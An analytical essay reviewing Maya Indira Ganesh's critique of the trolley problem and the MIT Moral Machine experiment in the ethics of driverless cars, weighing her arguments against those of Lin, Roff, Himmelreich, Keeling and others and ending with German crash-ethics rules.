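# Maya Indira Ganesh's critique of the trolley problem and the Moral Machine experiment

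## Ganesh's work on driverless cars and the argument in outline

Maya Indira Ganesh is a researcher of technology and culture at the University of Cambridge who has written about driverless cars since 2016. During that time, philosophers, engineers and journalists often discussed the ethics of these cars through imagined crashes in which the brakes fail and the software has to choose who dies, such as a passenger or a group of pedestrians. Ganesh thinks this is a misleading place to start, because crash dilemmas make ethics look like a calculation inside the car in the last second before impact. They also draw attention away from the people who build, test and maintain the car, and from everyone who has to live with it.

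Ganesh's objection to crash dilemmas concerns what people come to mean by "ethics" once they accept the dilemma as the model case. It would stand even if these dilemmas happened every day, unlike the more familiar complaint that they hardly ever happen. Ganesh's doctoral dissertation, *The ethical apparatus* (2021), grants that every digital decision ends in some specific output. Its concern is less with turning moral questions into numbers than with the habits of thought that take hold when people accept a machine's output as a suitable moral decision.

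### From a conference talk to a book

Ganesh came to the subject from outside academia, after more than a decade of research and activism on gender justice, security and free expression online. The Berggruen Institute's biography *Maya Indira Ganesh* lists work with UNICEF India and with Tactical Tech, a Berlin organisation concerned with digital security and privacy. Ganesh then earned a doctorate at Leuphana University in Lüneburg, Germany, and taught at Cambridge from October 2021 to July 2024, co-directing a master's course in AI ethics and society. According to ai@cam's profile *Maya Indira Ganesh*, Ganesh is now Associate Director (Research Culture & Partnerships) and a senior research fellow at the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and co-directs a programme there on narratives and justice. The staff page of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity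 lists much the same post in 2026.

Ganesh first made the argument in *A problem with trolleys*, a talk at the digital-society conference re:publica on 4 May 2016. In the abstract, she objects that the trolley problem, the thought experiment behind most crash dilemmas, is "reframing ethics in data societies in terms intelligible to engineering". More than two years later, researchers at MIT published the results of the Moral Machine, a website that asked the public whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. The critique therefore did not begin as a response to that study, though the study later became its main example.

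The 2016 abstract also claims that developers were using the trolley problem to build the learning algorithms in self-driving cars. Ganesh later dropped this claim, and by 2021 had concluded that the trolley problem's proponents only ever meant it as a provocation for engineers and manufacturers, and that industry had largely ignored it. This changes the argument a good deal, because if carmakers do not program from trolley cases, the damage cannot be in the cars' code, and Ganesh has to locate it in the research, journalism and policy around the cars.

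In December 2016, Ganesh spoke under the name mayameme at the Chaos Communication Congress, an annual hacker gathering in Germany. The talk, *Ethics in the data society* (2016), proposed that ethics might have more to do with power than with logic that can be programmed into a machine. Its abstract pointed to law and insurance, where discussion of ethics affects who is held accountable for what. Ganesh applied these ideas to driverless cars in two 2017 essays. *Accident Tourist* (2017) imagines arriving at the scene of a driverless car crash. *Entanglement* (2017) cites industry predictions that insurers would stop covering personal liability and start covering technical errors, as they do for cruise ships and airlines, and it treats the new "ethics" of machine learning as a form of accountability.

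In a lecture in Karlsruhe around 2019, *Ceci n'est pas Ethics*, Ganesh turned to how a computed ethics serves as a measure of a machine's autonomy. The title of the 2020 article "The ironies of autonomy" refers to Ganesh's observation that a car called autonomous still depends on people, who then take the blame when it fails. The 2021 dissertation combined the two strands, with crash dilemmas as one case and real crashes as the other.

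The dissertation became a book, *Auto-Correct* (2025), partly because German universities require doctoral candidates to publish. Ganesh gave a second reason in Dmitry Muravyov's interview *Irony is an opportunity for ambivalence*, recorded in April 2025, saying that the working professionals on the Cambridge course wanted theory they could read without being academics. Ganesh also suggested in the interview that this debate drop the word "ethics", which had lost its meaning through overuse, and that people argue openly about which values drive a society.

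### The trolley problem and what Foot wanted from it

The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the case in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two tracks, and the tram will kill either five workmen on the first or one on the second. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson retold the story in *The Trolley Problem* (1985), adding failed brakes and a spur of track to the right. Ganesh quotes Thomson's version in both the dissertation and the book.

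Teachers mostly use the trolley problem to introduce consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. In her dissertation, Ganesh contrasts this with deontology, the view that duties and rules can make an act right or wrong whatever its outcome. Women in Parenthesis (2020), which produced a teaching worksheet on the problem, points out that Foot used it more subtly.

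Foot thought we would say "without hesitation" that the driver should steer towards the one man, and Thomson reported that everybody she had asked thought turning the trolley permissible. The puzzle comes from a second case. A mob holds five hostages and demands a culprit for a crime, and a judge can save the five only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people are appalled by this, even though it would also sacrifice one life to save five.

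One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic thinkers used in arguments about abortion. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect, even if it would be wrong to aim at that harm. The doctrine distinguishes the driver, who foresees a death but does not aim at it, from the judge, whose plan requires one. Foot took the doctrine seriously but preferred another explanation, that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would be injuring one person to help others.

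Foot distinguished the two answers with the example of a hospital that can save five patients by making a gas whose fumes will kill a sixth, who cannot move. Her principle explains why making the gas is wrong, but double effect does not, because nobody intends the sixth patient's death.

Thomson challenged Foot's account with a case in which the driver has fainted and a passer-by can throw the switch. If the passer-by does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody, so on Foot's account he should leave the switch alone. Thomson thought he was permitted to throw it. She later decided that she had been wrong to reject Foot's solution, but *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, an article about her work, disputes this change of mind.

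Ganesh's account of Foot's purpose is about half right. In the dissertation, Ganesh writes that Foot invented the case to provoke discussion about women's rights to abortion, and in the book, about "women's rights over their bodies". Abortion is the subject of Foot's paper, but Foot makes no argument from women's rights. She sets aside the status of the fetus, tests a principle that Catholics invoked, and ends by writing that she has argued neither for nor against the rival views. In the hardest case, where doctors can save the mother only by killing a child who would otherwise survive, she thinks a strict parallel with older children might support the Catholic conclusion, though for a different reason. Ganesh's book also presents double effect as an exploration of killing and letting die, but Foot offered roughly that distinction as a replacement for the doctrine.

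The mistake does little harm to Ganesh's argument, which is about how people used the trolley problem decades later. A closer reading of Foot would have helped the argument. Foot compared the tram case, whose answer she considered obvious, with the case of the judge. Without the judge, the tram case becomes a question about choosing victims, which is roughly how it entered the debate about driverless cars.

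### Machine ethics and the ethical apparatus

Machine ethics is the research field that tries to build moral decision-making into machines. Ganesh divides its work into an engineering problem (how to encode values so that a machine acts on them) and a moral problem (which values to encode). Value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, is closely related. The proposals Ganesh collects in the dissertation include an "ethics knob" for moving between moral settings, bots that learn a person's preferences and act on them, a ranking of accident outcomes, and voting systems.

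Ganesh's list of work in the field is a loose collection. It includes Deon, an ethics checklist for programmers that leaves the judgement to humans, and a Mobileye scheme that derives rules for safe driving from the 37 most common kinds of road accident. Neither looks much like a machine deciding whom to kill, so the list covers a broader field than Ganesh's critique does.

Ganesh does not reject all of machine ethics. In the book, Ganesh welcomes efforts to stop language models from giving racist or misogynist answers. In the interview, Ganesh says that the approach works at small scales but not for something as complex as driverless cars in cities. When Muravyov asked whether it could be useful as long as nobody called it "ethics", Ganesh agreed.

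Ganesh's objection to the word "ethical" is clearest in her discussion of *Ethical Things*, an artwork by the designers Simone Rebaudengo and Matthieu Cherubini that appears in both the dissertation and the book. It includes a table fan that sits between two people and decides which of them to cool, using data such as their weight, religion and education. When the data do not settle the matter, the fan passes the question to a paid worker online. One worker chose the heavier person because, the worker said, fat people sweat more. "Ethical" normally describes a person or a practice, but applied to the fan it means only that someone has programmed a device to return a certain kind of output. Ganesh thinks the car debate slides between these two meanings.

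To study how that happens, Ganesh uses the idea of an "ethical apparatus". The French philosopher Michel Foucault used "apparatus" (*dispositif*) to mean a mixed collection of institutions, laws, measures, scientific statements and moral ideas, and above all the relations between them. Ganesh's version covers the experts, institutions, measures, stories and machines that together define what counts as "ethical" or "autonomous". Ganesh also draws on the feminist theorist Karen Barad's idea that a measuring device helps to shape what people can know with it. For example, a scale that stops at 100 can't show a value of 101, although that value may well exist.

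In California, for example, companies that test driverless cars must report "disengagements", times when the human test driver has to take over from the software. A company can improve its figure by testing on empty highways, but people still read the figure as a measure of how autonomous the car is. Ganesh thinks crash dilemmas likewise supply a test for ethics, and that "ethical" comes to mean passing it.

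The concept of the apparatus is useful for tracing links of this kind, but much weaker as an explanation. Ganesh says the apparatus is not a visible assembly of parts that one could map, and she includes films, engineering standards, philosophers and camera software in it. This makes it unclear what evidence would count against the concept.

### Three views of the same car

Ganesh also argues that "the driverless car" is at least three things at once: an imagined robot, a data infrastructure and an ordinary automobile. The description of the Karlsruhe lecture illustrates why this matters for ethics with the example of a child who runs into the street after her dog, which is chasing a cyclist.

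Crash dilemmas and much of the marketing for driverless cars rely on the idea that the car is a robot that has taken over from the human driver. If it is, the question is what it should decide and whom it should avoid hitting. John Krafcik, then head of the driverless car company Waymo, described its product in 2020 as a replacement for a licensed driver. Ganesh replies in the book that the fully autonomous car exists only in the future. That is true of a car that can go anywhere a person can drive, but Waymo already carries passengers in parts of several American cities with nobody at the wheel, so the robot driver is closer to reality than it was when Ganesh began.

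If the car is seen as a data infrastructure, its "brain" is spread across cameras, laser sensors, maps, remote servers and the firms that supply them. Ganesh reproduces a 2017 chart showing 263 companies working on the technology. The questions about the child then become whether the training images included enough running children, who labelled the images, and which company is responsible if the software misclassifies her.

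In the third view, a driverless car is a car like any other, on roads shaped by a century of driving. Someone who takes this view would ask why fast traffic runs through a street where children play, and who has to give way to whom. Ganesh's historical example is jaywalking. Early in the motor age, American pedestrians used to horse-drawn carriages misjudged the speed of cars and ran out in front of them, and in response this behaviour was made an offence. Ganesh sees a parallel in the AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2018 statement that pedestrians would need to be "lawful and considerate" around driverless cars.

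The robot question remains on the other two views, since the software must still do something when the child appears. Ganesh objects that this question has crowded out the rest.

### How Ganesh studied the subject

Ganesh did the research from 2016 to 2020, reading philosophy papers, press coverage, company material and official crash reports, and visiting sites including the office of the MIT group behind the Moral Machine. Ganesh also held 20 long interviews with experts in Germany, India and the United States, in fields from law and computer science to mapping and automotive engineering. Two further interviews were with Tesla owners, and Ganesh went on a test drive with one of them. Ganesh discloses that Daimler and the Volkswagen Foundation were among the organisations that directly or indirectly supported the work.

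The interviews followed no set list of questions, and Ganesh warns against treating them as equivalent. Many roboticists, scientists and software engineers ignored her requests to talk, while policy makers, lawyers and engineers at car companies were more willing. She therefore heard more from people trying to make sense of the software than from people writing it.

Research like Ganesh's can establish what particular experts meant by a term, and how an idea passed from a philosophy paper into a newspaper or a policy document. For example, her finding that the trolley problem was first applied to driverless cars as a provocation is believable because she asked people who took part in the debate. Her central claim is harder to establish this way. We cannot learn from twenty conversations how many engineers or members of the public came to think of ethics as a calculation. Showing that crash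 dilemmas drew attention away from other problems would require comparing what newspapers, funders and regulators discussed before and after the dilemmas became popular.

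## The trolley problem as a model for driverless car ethics

### How the dilemma reached the public

Philosophers had discussed Foot's runaway tram for decades before anyone applied it to driverless cars. When Ganesh asked in 2018 who had done so first, Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, replied with a short history he had written for a reporter. In a 2008 book, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen suggested that the trolley problem could really arise in robotics, though their example was a driverless train. In 2012, Gary Marcus described a similar choice for cars in *The New Yorker* without mentioning trolleys. Lin said it was "technically true" that he was the first to connect the trolley problem to driverless cars explicitly, but he thought the connection was so obvious that someone else would eventually have made it.

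Someone else may have made this comparison earlier. *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley*, a 2015 Robohub column, is by someone who raised a version of the trolley problem in early 2012. The point then was that questions about the design of automated vehicles do not always have one right answer, and that engineers should not presume to know the right one.

Lin and Jason Millar, an engineer turned philosopher at the University of Ottawa, told Ganesh that they meant their crash cases only to provoke discussion. Millar said so many journalists asked for interviews that he, Lin and the transport researcher Noah Goodall had to divide the requests among themselves. He blamed the media more than scholars for reducing the subject to trolley cases, though he admitted that he and Lin had in effect promoted them. The dilemma soon appeared in television series, podcasts, TED talks and internet memes.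 Ganesh compares it to a party game and notes that it also gets people talking about the product, as marketers want.

Other ethicists gave Ganesh similar accounts. Cansu Canca thought trolley cases were good for raising questions, but that answering them took deeper analysis. Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher then working in Silicon Valley, said the trolley problem was only ever one provocation among others. He added that technology companies like to have academics around and "like to be seen to be learning stuff".

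These recollections come from people who had reason to play down their own part, but they agree with each other, and the Robohub column supports their account of what the early cases were for. They are weaker evidence that press demand was the main reason the trolley problem spread, since Lin was also giving talks and writing articles.

### The tunnel and the two motorcyclists

In Millar's thought experiment, a man called Steve is riding in a driverless car on a single-lane mountain road. Just before a tunnel, a child runs out and trips in front of the car, which cannot brake in time. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill Steve.

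In Lin's case, the car is on an expressway behind an open truck. A rope works loose, and heavy objects are about to fall. The car can avoid them by swerving left into a motorcyclist without a helmet, or right into a motorcyclist with one, who is more likely to survive.

To choose well, the car would have to predict that the load will fall and that braking will not be enough. It would have to detect both riders and tell a helmet from a hood or dark hair. It would also have to estimate each rider's chance of dying at that speed and the danger to its own passengers if it stays in its lane, and any of these estimates could be wrong.

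Suppose, to use invented figures, that a collision would kill 60 in 100 riders without helmets and 40 in 100 with them. A car that must hit one of two riders, and is programmed to minimise deaths, will always steer into the one with the helmet. This punishes people for protecting themselves, and if riders learn of the rule, some may stop wearing helmets. They would then be less safe in ordinary crashes, which are much more common than this dilemma, so the rule could cause more deaths than it prevents.

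Steering left protects the careful rider, but it kills 20 more people in every 100 such crashes and punishes riding without a helmet far more harshly than a traffic court would. Choosing at random favours neither rider and kills 50 people in every 100 crashes. Staying in the lane leaves the danger with the passengers, who might prefer to buy a different car. Lawlor (2022) defends a rule close to this last one in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, arguing that a car should swerve to avoid a person or vehicle only if it can do so without putting others at risk.

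The case has some value because it shows that a rule installed in many cars becomes a policy that people on the road will respond to. But it leaves out the most practical questions, such as who tied the rope and why the car was following an open load so closely.

### Ganesh's objections

Ganesh's earliest complaint was that the trolley problem turns ethics into something engineers can compute. The main example in *Entanglement* is a proposal by Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim to rank every crash outcome numerically and calculate the best choice. Manufacturers could then offer drivers a "moral navigation system", like a menu of privacy settings. Researchers did publish such proposals, which supports her objection, but it doesn't apply to everyone who used trolley cases. Millar concluded from his tunnel case that engineers should think about which decisions they hand to a machine and how much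 say they leave to its user.

In the dissertation, Ganesh adds that the dilemma makes computers seem more capable than people, because it poses a question people cannot answer and implies that a machine could. This is her interpretation of the story, and it would take a study of readers to know whether they came away with that impression.

Ganesh also objects to how these stories portray the car. It decides alone, as if it were what Ganesh calls a "neoliberal, individualised, subject", meaning a self-reliant individual who acts on guidelines and feedback and answers for the results. (Ganesh credits the idea to the scholar Martha Poon.) An ethical failure then looks like a failure of the car's own morality, and the stories leave out the organisations and laws around it. This describes the stories accurately, but people who discuss them can still consider the organisations. Lawlor's argument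 against swerving appeals to how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed. Lin has argued that programmers bear more responsibility than a startled human driver because they have time to get the decision right.

The dilemma also focuses on a single instant. Ganesh argues that asking which way the car should swerve leaves out the places and circumstances that produced the emergency, as well as larger questions about city space, public infrastructure and energy use. I find this the best supported of the objections, because anyone can check it against the cases.

 

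Ganesh argues that the debate runs in a "closed loop", in which scholars create the concern they then propose to solve. They imagine a car that has to choose its victims, point out that it has no ethics for doing so, and offer to supply one. Ganesh compares this with nanotechnology, where "speculative ethics" made a merely possible future seem inevitable, and with genetic engineering, where the Asilomar principles of 1975 left ethical oversight of the research to geneticists. On this account, concern about ethics allowed both industries to work with little outside interference.

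The interviews support part of this, since they show scholars and journalists encouraging each other's interest. But Ganesh goes too far in saying that no concern should have existed. A footnote in the dissertation mentions police in North Wales who deliberately ran over a dog on a motorway to protect motorists, so people do sometimes have to choose between harms on the road.

The claim about industry's motives is much weaker. Ganesh introduces it with "Perhaps" and cites no company document or interview at that point. Himmelreich's remark about companies wanting to be seen learning comes closest to supporting it, but that remark concerns their reputation rather than regulation. Ganesh also writes that the trolley problem emphasises the need for regulation, which would make it an odd tool for avoiding regulation.

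Some people close to the industry wanted less of this debate. *The Trolley Problem*, an article by Zenzic, a British organisation that promotes self-driving vehicles, warns that obsessing about such cases could damage the safety improvements the technology might bring. Freewheeling's blog post *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* suggests that companies avoid the subject because being open about ethics would be a public relations nightmare. That is speculation too, and companies have not avoided the subject altogether. Ganesh reports that Lin advises many car and technology firms, and that Himmelreich worked on ethics with engineers at a technology company. Carmakers might have benefited from the debate whether they wanted it or not, but to show that they did, Ganesh would need a case in which a regulator accepted talk about ethics in place of a rule.

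In her last objection, Ganesh borrows the term "necroethics" from the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, who writes about armed drones. Ethics is traditionally about living and dying well, and Chamayou uses "necroethics" for a doctrine of killing well. He argues that once people accept that drones are precise, they discuss accuracy and casualty figures instead of the moral problem of drone warfare. In *Accident Tourist*, an essay for The Society Pages, Ganesh sees the same shift in the debate about driverless cars. She adds in her dissertation that software would relieve people of the discomfort of making terrible choices.

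The analogy has an obvious weakness, because armies use armed drones to kill people and nobody buys a car for that purpose. Software also probably does not remove the discomfort, since somebody has to write or approve the rule. The comparison works better as a warning about debates in which people take the deaths for granted and discuss only how to distribute them.

### Lin's defence of artificial cases

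A more common complaint about crash dilemmas is that they are unrealistic. Julian De Freitas and colleagues argue in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* that such dilemmas are too contrived to inform engineering or policy. Lin told Ganesh that this misses the point. He wrote that laboratory experiments are also "fake", because they create conditions that do not occur in the real world, yet nobody complains about them. The artificial setting lets the philosopher isolate one consideration, such as whether the number of people harmed matters.

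Ganesh answers that science is collective and accountable, while a thought experiment is a form of reflection. Ganesh also faults Lin for presenting the model without enough caveats to a public that grew up with Hollywood robots.

Lin is right that artificiality is not in itself a defect, and Ganesh's answer partly attacks a stronger claim than Lin made, that thought experiments produce the same kind of knowledge as laboratory experiments. Still, the difference Ganesh points to matters. A laboratory experiment can surprise the person who designed it, and others can repeat it, whereas a thought experiment produces only people's judgements about an imagined case. The complaint about caveats is less fair. Santa Clara University's *Modern variations on the trolley problem* quotes Lin's warning that the problem's fame "can shield you from considering a wider range of dilemmas", although this caveat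 did not spread as widely as the dilemma.

### Roff and Himmelreich on how cars decide

Ganesh draws on Heather Roff's *The folly of trolleys* (2018), which starts with the mathematics of how a driverless car makes decisions. Roff expects these cars to use something like a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for making a series of decisions with incomplete information. The car assigns probabilities to possible states of the road, acts, and then revises the probabilities using new sensor data. Training gives it a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on these probabilities to maximize reward over time.

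A trolley case has one decision and outcomes that are certain, so it describes this process badly. Engineers would also have to train the car on such cases hundreds or thousands of times and specify the right answer beforehand. Roff concludes, "Unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help." Roff would rather examine the rewards that engineers choose and the effects of the cars on cities. For example, shops might send driverless deliveries to wealthy customers while people in poor districts remain far from fresh food.

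In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) doubts that a driverless car could often be in a trolley case. The crash must be unavoidable, yet the car must have enough control to choose who is harmed. If its systems have failed, it probably can't choose. If it is working and moving slowly, it can choose, but its passenger will probably survive hitting a wall, so the two possible harms are no longer equal. At a speed that would kill the passenger, the car may have too little control to steer. Himmelreich presents this as a tension that depends on engineering facts, not as proof that such cases are impossible.

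He also thinks trolley cases are about an individual's moral answer, when a society that disagrees about morality needs a political compromise. His alternative is to study ordinary situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with a limited view. One driver's habits make little difference there, but software determines how every car running it behaves. Copying human drivers would not solve the problem, because they yield differently to pedestrians of different races and ages. The law can make this worse, because damages in the United States depend partly on the victim's lost income, which gives manufacturers a reason to make cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods.

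### Keeling's defence, and where Ganesh differs

*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) is the most thorough defence of trolley cases. Geoff Keeling grants, for the sake of argument, that such cases will never happen to real cars. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes gases that do not exist but still helps to predict how real gases behave. Similarly, an idealised case can show which features of an action matter morally.

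Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. A driverless car can brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but knocking him away from the crowd. If minimising harm were all that mattered, the car would have to kill the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake, which suggests that the difference between doing harm and allowing it also matters.

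Keeling has an answer to the point about uncertainty too. On the standard theory of choice under risk, the car should pick the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ cr(*w*) × u(*a*, *w*)

Here cr(*w*) is the car's degree of belief that the world is in state *w*, and u(*a*, *w*) is the moral value of what happens if it does *a* in that state. The car's uncertainty is represented by cr. Trolley cases help to settle what should count in u, which a designer has to decide whether or not the outcomes are certain. This partly answers Roff, who also wants people to examine what the car's designers tell it to value.

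Keeling concedes that algorithms which take trolley cases as inputs and return instructions for a crash rely on knowledge the car will not have, and that they fit poorly with software that learns from data. Keeling wants trolley cases to inform discussions between philosophers, engineers and others about what matters, not to serve as code.

Even a sound principle may not produce the behaviour people expect. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants to train the car on unavoidable crashes. The other replies that this could make it worse at ordinary driving and cause more crashes overall. If the second programmer is right, saving the most lives means choosing a car that will occasionally hit five people instead of one. More broadly, Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident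 Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, still describes the usefulness of the comparison with the trolley problem as controversial.

Keeling's defence does not answer much of Ganesh's critique, because trolley cases can be relevant, as he argues, without deserving so much attention. Keeling also compares cases to find out why our judgements differ, as Foot did with the driver and the judge, whereas the public version of the trolley problem usually presents one case for people to judge.

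Roff comes closest to Ganesh, using Foucault to discuss how driverless cars could reorganise cities and change what people regard as normal behaviour. But Roff and Himmelreich mainly want to replace a bad question about the ethics of cars with better ones. Ganesh asks what happens to the idea of ethics when people look for it in a machine's decisions, and that worry also applies to Himmelreich's crosswalk example. A policy for every crossing in a city would turn far more of ethics into computation than a rule for rare crashes would. But Himmelreich's approach gives engineers and regulators a way to start discussing how fast the car should approach the crosswalk, which Ganesh's objection to computed ethics does not.

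## The Moral Machine experiment

### Thirteen crashes on a website

In June 2016, the month after Ganesh first spoke about trolleys at re:publica, researchers at the MIT Media Lab opened the Moral Machine to the public. They wanted to find out what people thought a driverless car should do in an unavoidable crash. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

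Each scene showed a visitor two pictures of the same car with failed brakes, staying on course in one and swerving in the other. Each outcome killed one group of up to five characters and spared another. In one scene, the car would kill either three elderly people crossing against the signal or its own passengers (a man, a woman and a boy). The visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred, and each session had 13 scenes.

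Twelve of the 13 scenes tested gender, age, fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) and the number of lives, with two scenes for each. The software also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Ganesh lists seven of these nine factors, leaving out the number of lives and the choice between swerving and staying on course. Ganesh also illustrates social status with doctors and thieves, but the researchers included doctors and criminals mostly for variety and measured status with other characters.

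Some of Ganesh's figures also need correcting. The dissertation twice correctly gives the number of responses as 39.6 million, but once gives it as 36.9 million, probably a transposition of two digits. It also gives the number of visitors as three million, while the accepted manuscript by Awad and colleagues gives "over 2.3 million people". These errors don't affect the argument. A more important error is that Ganesh describes some countries as valuing the old over the young, or preferring pedestrians who break the law. The researchers described weaker preferences for the young and the law-abiding in such countries, not reversed ones.

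### What the numbers measure

For each factor, the researchers calculated how much one characteristic changed a group's chance of being spared, averaged over everything else in the scenes. For age, the measure is:

ΔP = P(spared | young) − P(spared | elderly)

Suppose, for illustration, that visitors choose between young and elderly people in 1,000 scenes and spare the young in 700. The young then have a 0.7 chance of being spared and the elderly 0.3, so ΔP is 0.4. The actual ΔP for age was 0.49, which is what we would see if visitors spared the young about three times in four.

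ΔP does not measure how many people hold the preference. A ΔP of 0.4 could mean that every visitor spares the young in seven scenes out of ten, or that 40% of visitors always spare the young and the rest ignore age.

The strongest preferences Awad and colleagues found were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors had only a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. Of the individual characters, they spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman most often. They spared the criminal less often than the dog but more often than the cat.

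The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. Southern respondents had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in more unequal countries treated rich and poor characters more unequally.

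The Moral Machine researchers acknowledge that their respondents were self-selected and may not represent their countries, and they warn policymakers against treating the data as conclusive. Their scenarios also assumed that every death was certain and every character perfectly recognisable, which no real car could count on. Even the players could not always identify the characters. Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, report that some relatives who tried the game took a figure with a medical symbol for a doctor and others for a patient, and chose differently as a result.

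### Do the answers show what people want?

Jason Millar, whose tunnel case helped to make crash dilemmas popular, told Ganesh that the project was "more behavioural economics than ethics" and had returned the discussion to the trolley problem. Ganesh thinks it did something new. The trolley problem is a hard case for people to reason about, and much of machine ethics consisted of attempts to write rules. The Moral Machine collects answers from which a statistical model can calculate which lives to favour.

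Ganesh argues that answers to the Moral Machine become "ground truth", the reference data that developers use to train or check a machine learning model. The model then represents the people around a car in terms of risk, and the car acts on that representation. Finally, the street has to become readable to the model. Ganesh calls this computational governance, the ordering of people and places through the categories and risk calculations of computer systems.

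The Moral Machine's crash scenes gave visitors no way to say that a characteristic should not count. To test how much this mattered, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, divided 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups. The first group had to choose, for example, between a car that kills men to save women and one that does the opposite, and 87.7% saved the women. The second group could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9% did. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

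The Moral Machine team objected to the wording in a published reply. They noted that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, although it could equally be described as killing "indiscriminately". Bigman and Gray had tried to rule out an effect of wording with a second study of 843 Americans, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment was still 92.6% for gender and 84.7% for social status. But 53.1% now preferred to spare pedestrians who obeyed the law, and the Moral Machine team pointed out that support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half the questions.

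The authors also had unpublished data of their own. After the 13 scenes, visitors could set a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment, and 585,531 people moved at least one. They still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and the law-abiding. For gender, fitness and social status, the most common setting was equal treatment. But the same visitors had favoured high-status characters in the crash scenes, and the authors accept that people would probably be unhappy if a car acted on that bias.

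The two sides largely agree that people do not want cars to choose by gender, fitness or status. They disagree about children. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to treat children and elderly people the same. The sliders are an imperfect test of this, because each one started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, and the visitor had just spent 13 rounds choosing victims.

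Bigman and Gray's finding supports Barad's point about measuring devices, which Ganesh adopts, better than most of the dissertation's evidence does, because a form with two options cannot record a wish for equal treatment. Yet Ganesh cites Bigman and Gray only on whether the sample was representative.

### A car that takes a vote

Some of the researchers did propose using the data to automate decisions. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors. Three of its authors, including the project's leader, Iyad Rahwan, also worked on the *Nature* paper.

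Their software describes each possible outcome of a crash as a list of features, *x*. From a visitor's choices it learns a list of weights, β, one for each feature. It averages the weights of all *N* visitors in advance, because a car would have no time to consult a million models in an emergency:

β̄ = (1/*N*) Σ βᵢ

In an emergency, the car multiplies each feature of an outcome by its average weight, adds up the results and picks the outcome with the highest score.

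In an invented case, three voters score outcomes on two features, the number of people spared and the number of children among them. All three give one point per person. The first adds nothing for a child, the second adds one point and the third adds two, so on average a child gets one extra point. With these average scores, sparing three adults earns 3 points and sparing two children earns 4. The car therefore spares the children, although the first voter thinks age should not matter and would have saved the three adults.

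Ganesh's second step therefore describes this proposal fairly, except that Ganesh says Noothigattu and colleagues aim to crowdsource a ground truth. In fact, they start from the absence of agreed "ground-truth ethical principles" and offer voting as a way to decide without them. This is a more modest claim about ethics, though the difference would matter little to anyone the car might hit.

The proposal also has limits that Ganesh does not mention. The car would hold its vote only if every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law did not settle what to do. Noothigattu and colleagues tested the system on data, not in a vehicle, and their co-author Ariel Procaccia told The Outline that it was a proof of concept and not ready for deployment.

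They also warn against treating preferences as measures of how much people are worth. Writing about a similar project on kidney transplants, they note that if people prefer a young patient to an old one nine times out of ten, it does not follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much to society. The same caution applies to the Moral Machine's ΔP. Ganesh's worry about calculating whose life is worth more fits the voting system, which scores outcomes, better than it fits the survey results.

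Ganesh later described the project more mildly. *What Is an Autonomous Vehicle?*, the first chapter of the book *Auto-Correct*, concludes from interviews that the Moral Machine was only meant to provoke thought. The voting paper makes that hard to accept. Awad and colleagues present their survey as the start of a global conversation, but even they hope that machines will "unerringly follow" the moral preferences a community settles on.

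### What regulators did

There is no public evidence that a carmaker or regulator has adopted the Moral Machine's preferences, and the best-known official rules contradict some of them. A German government commission on automated driving published these ethical rules in 2017, before the experiment's results came out. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, as the website's visitors did. Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, but it prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age.

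Awad and colleagues noted that the commission's view conflicted with the public's preference for sparing children. They predicted a strong backlash when a driverless car sacrifices a child, but did not conclude that governments must follow public opinion. Germany kept to the commission's view. Since 2021, its road traffic law has required driverless cars to give no weight to personal characteristics when they cannot avoid endangering someone's life.

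The German rules limit Ganesh's argument, because a government considered the ethics of crashes and refused to rank people, so the debate did not push German policy towards statistics about whose life counts. But they also support it, because the law still treats a crash choice as something for the manufacturer to settle in the car's design, which is the habit of thought Ganesh describes.

### Trolley cases as simplified traffic

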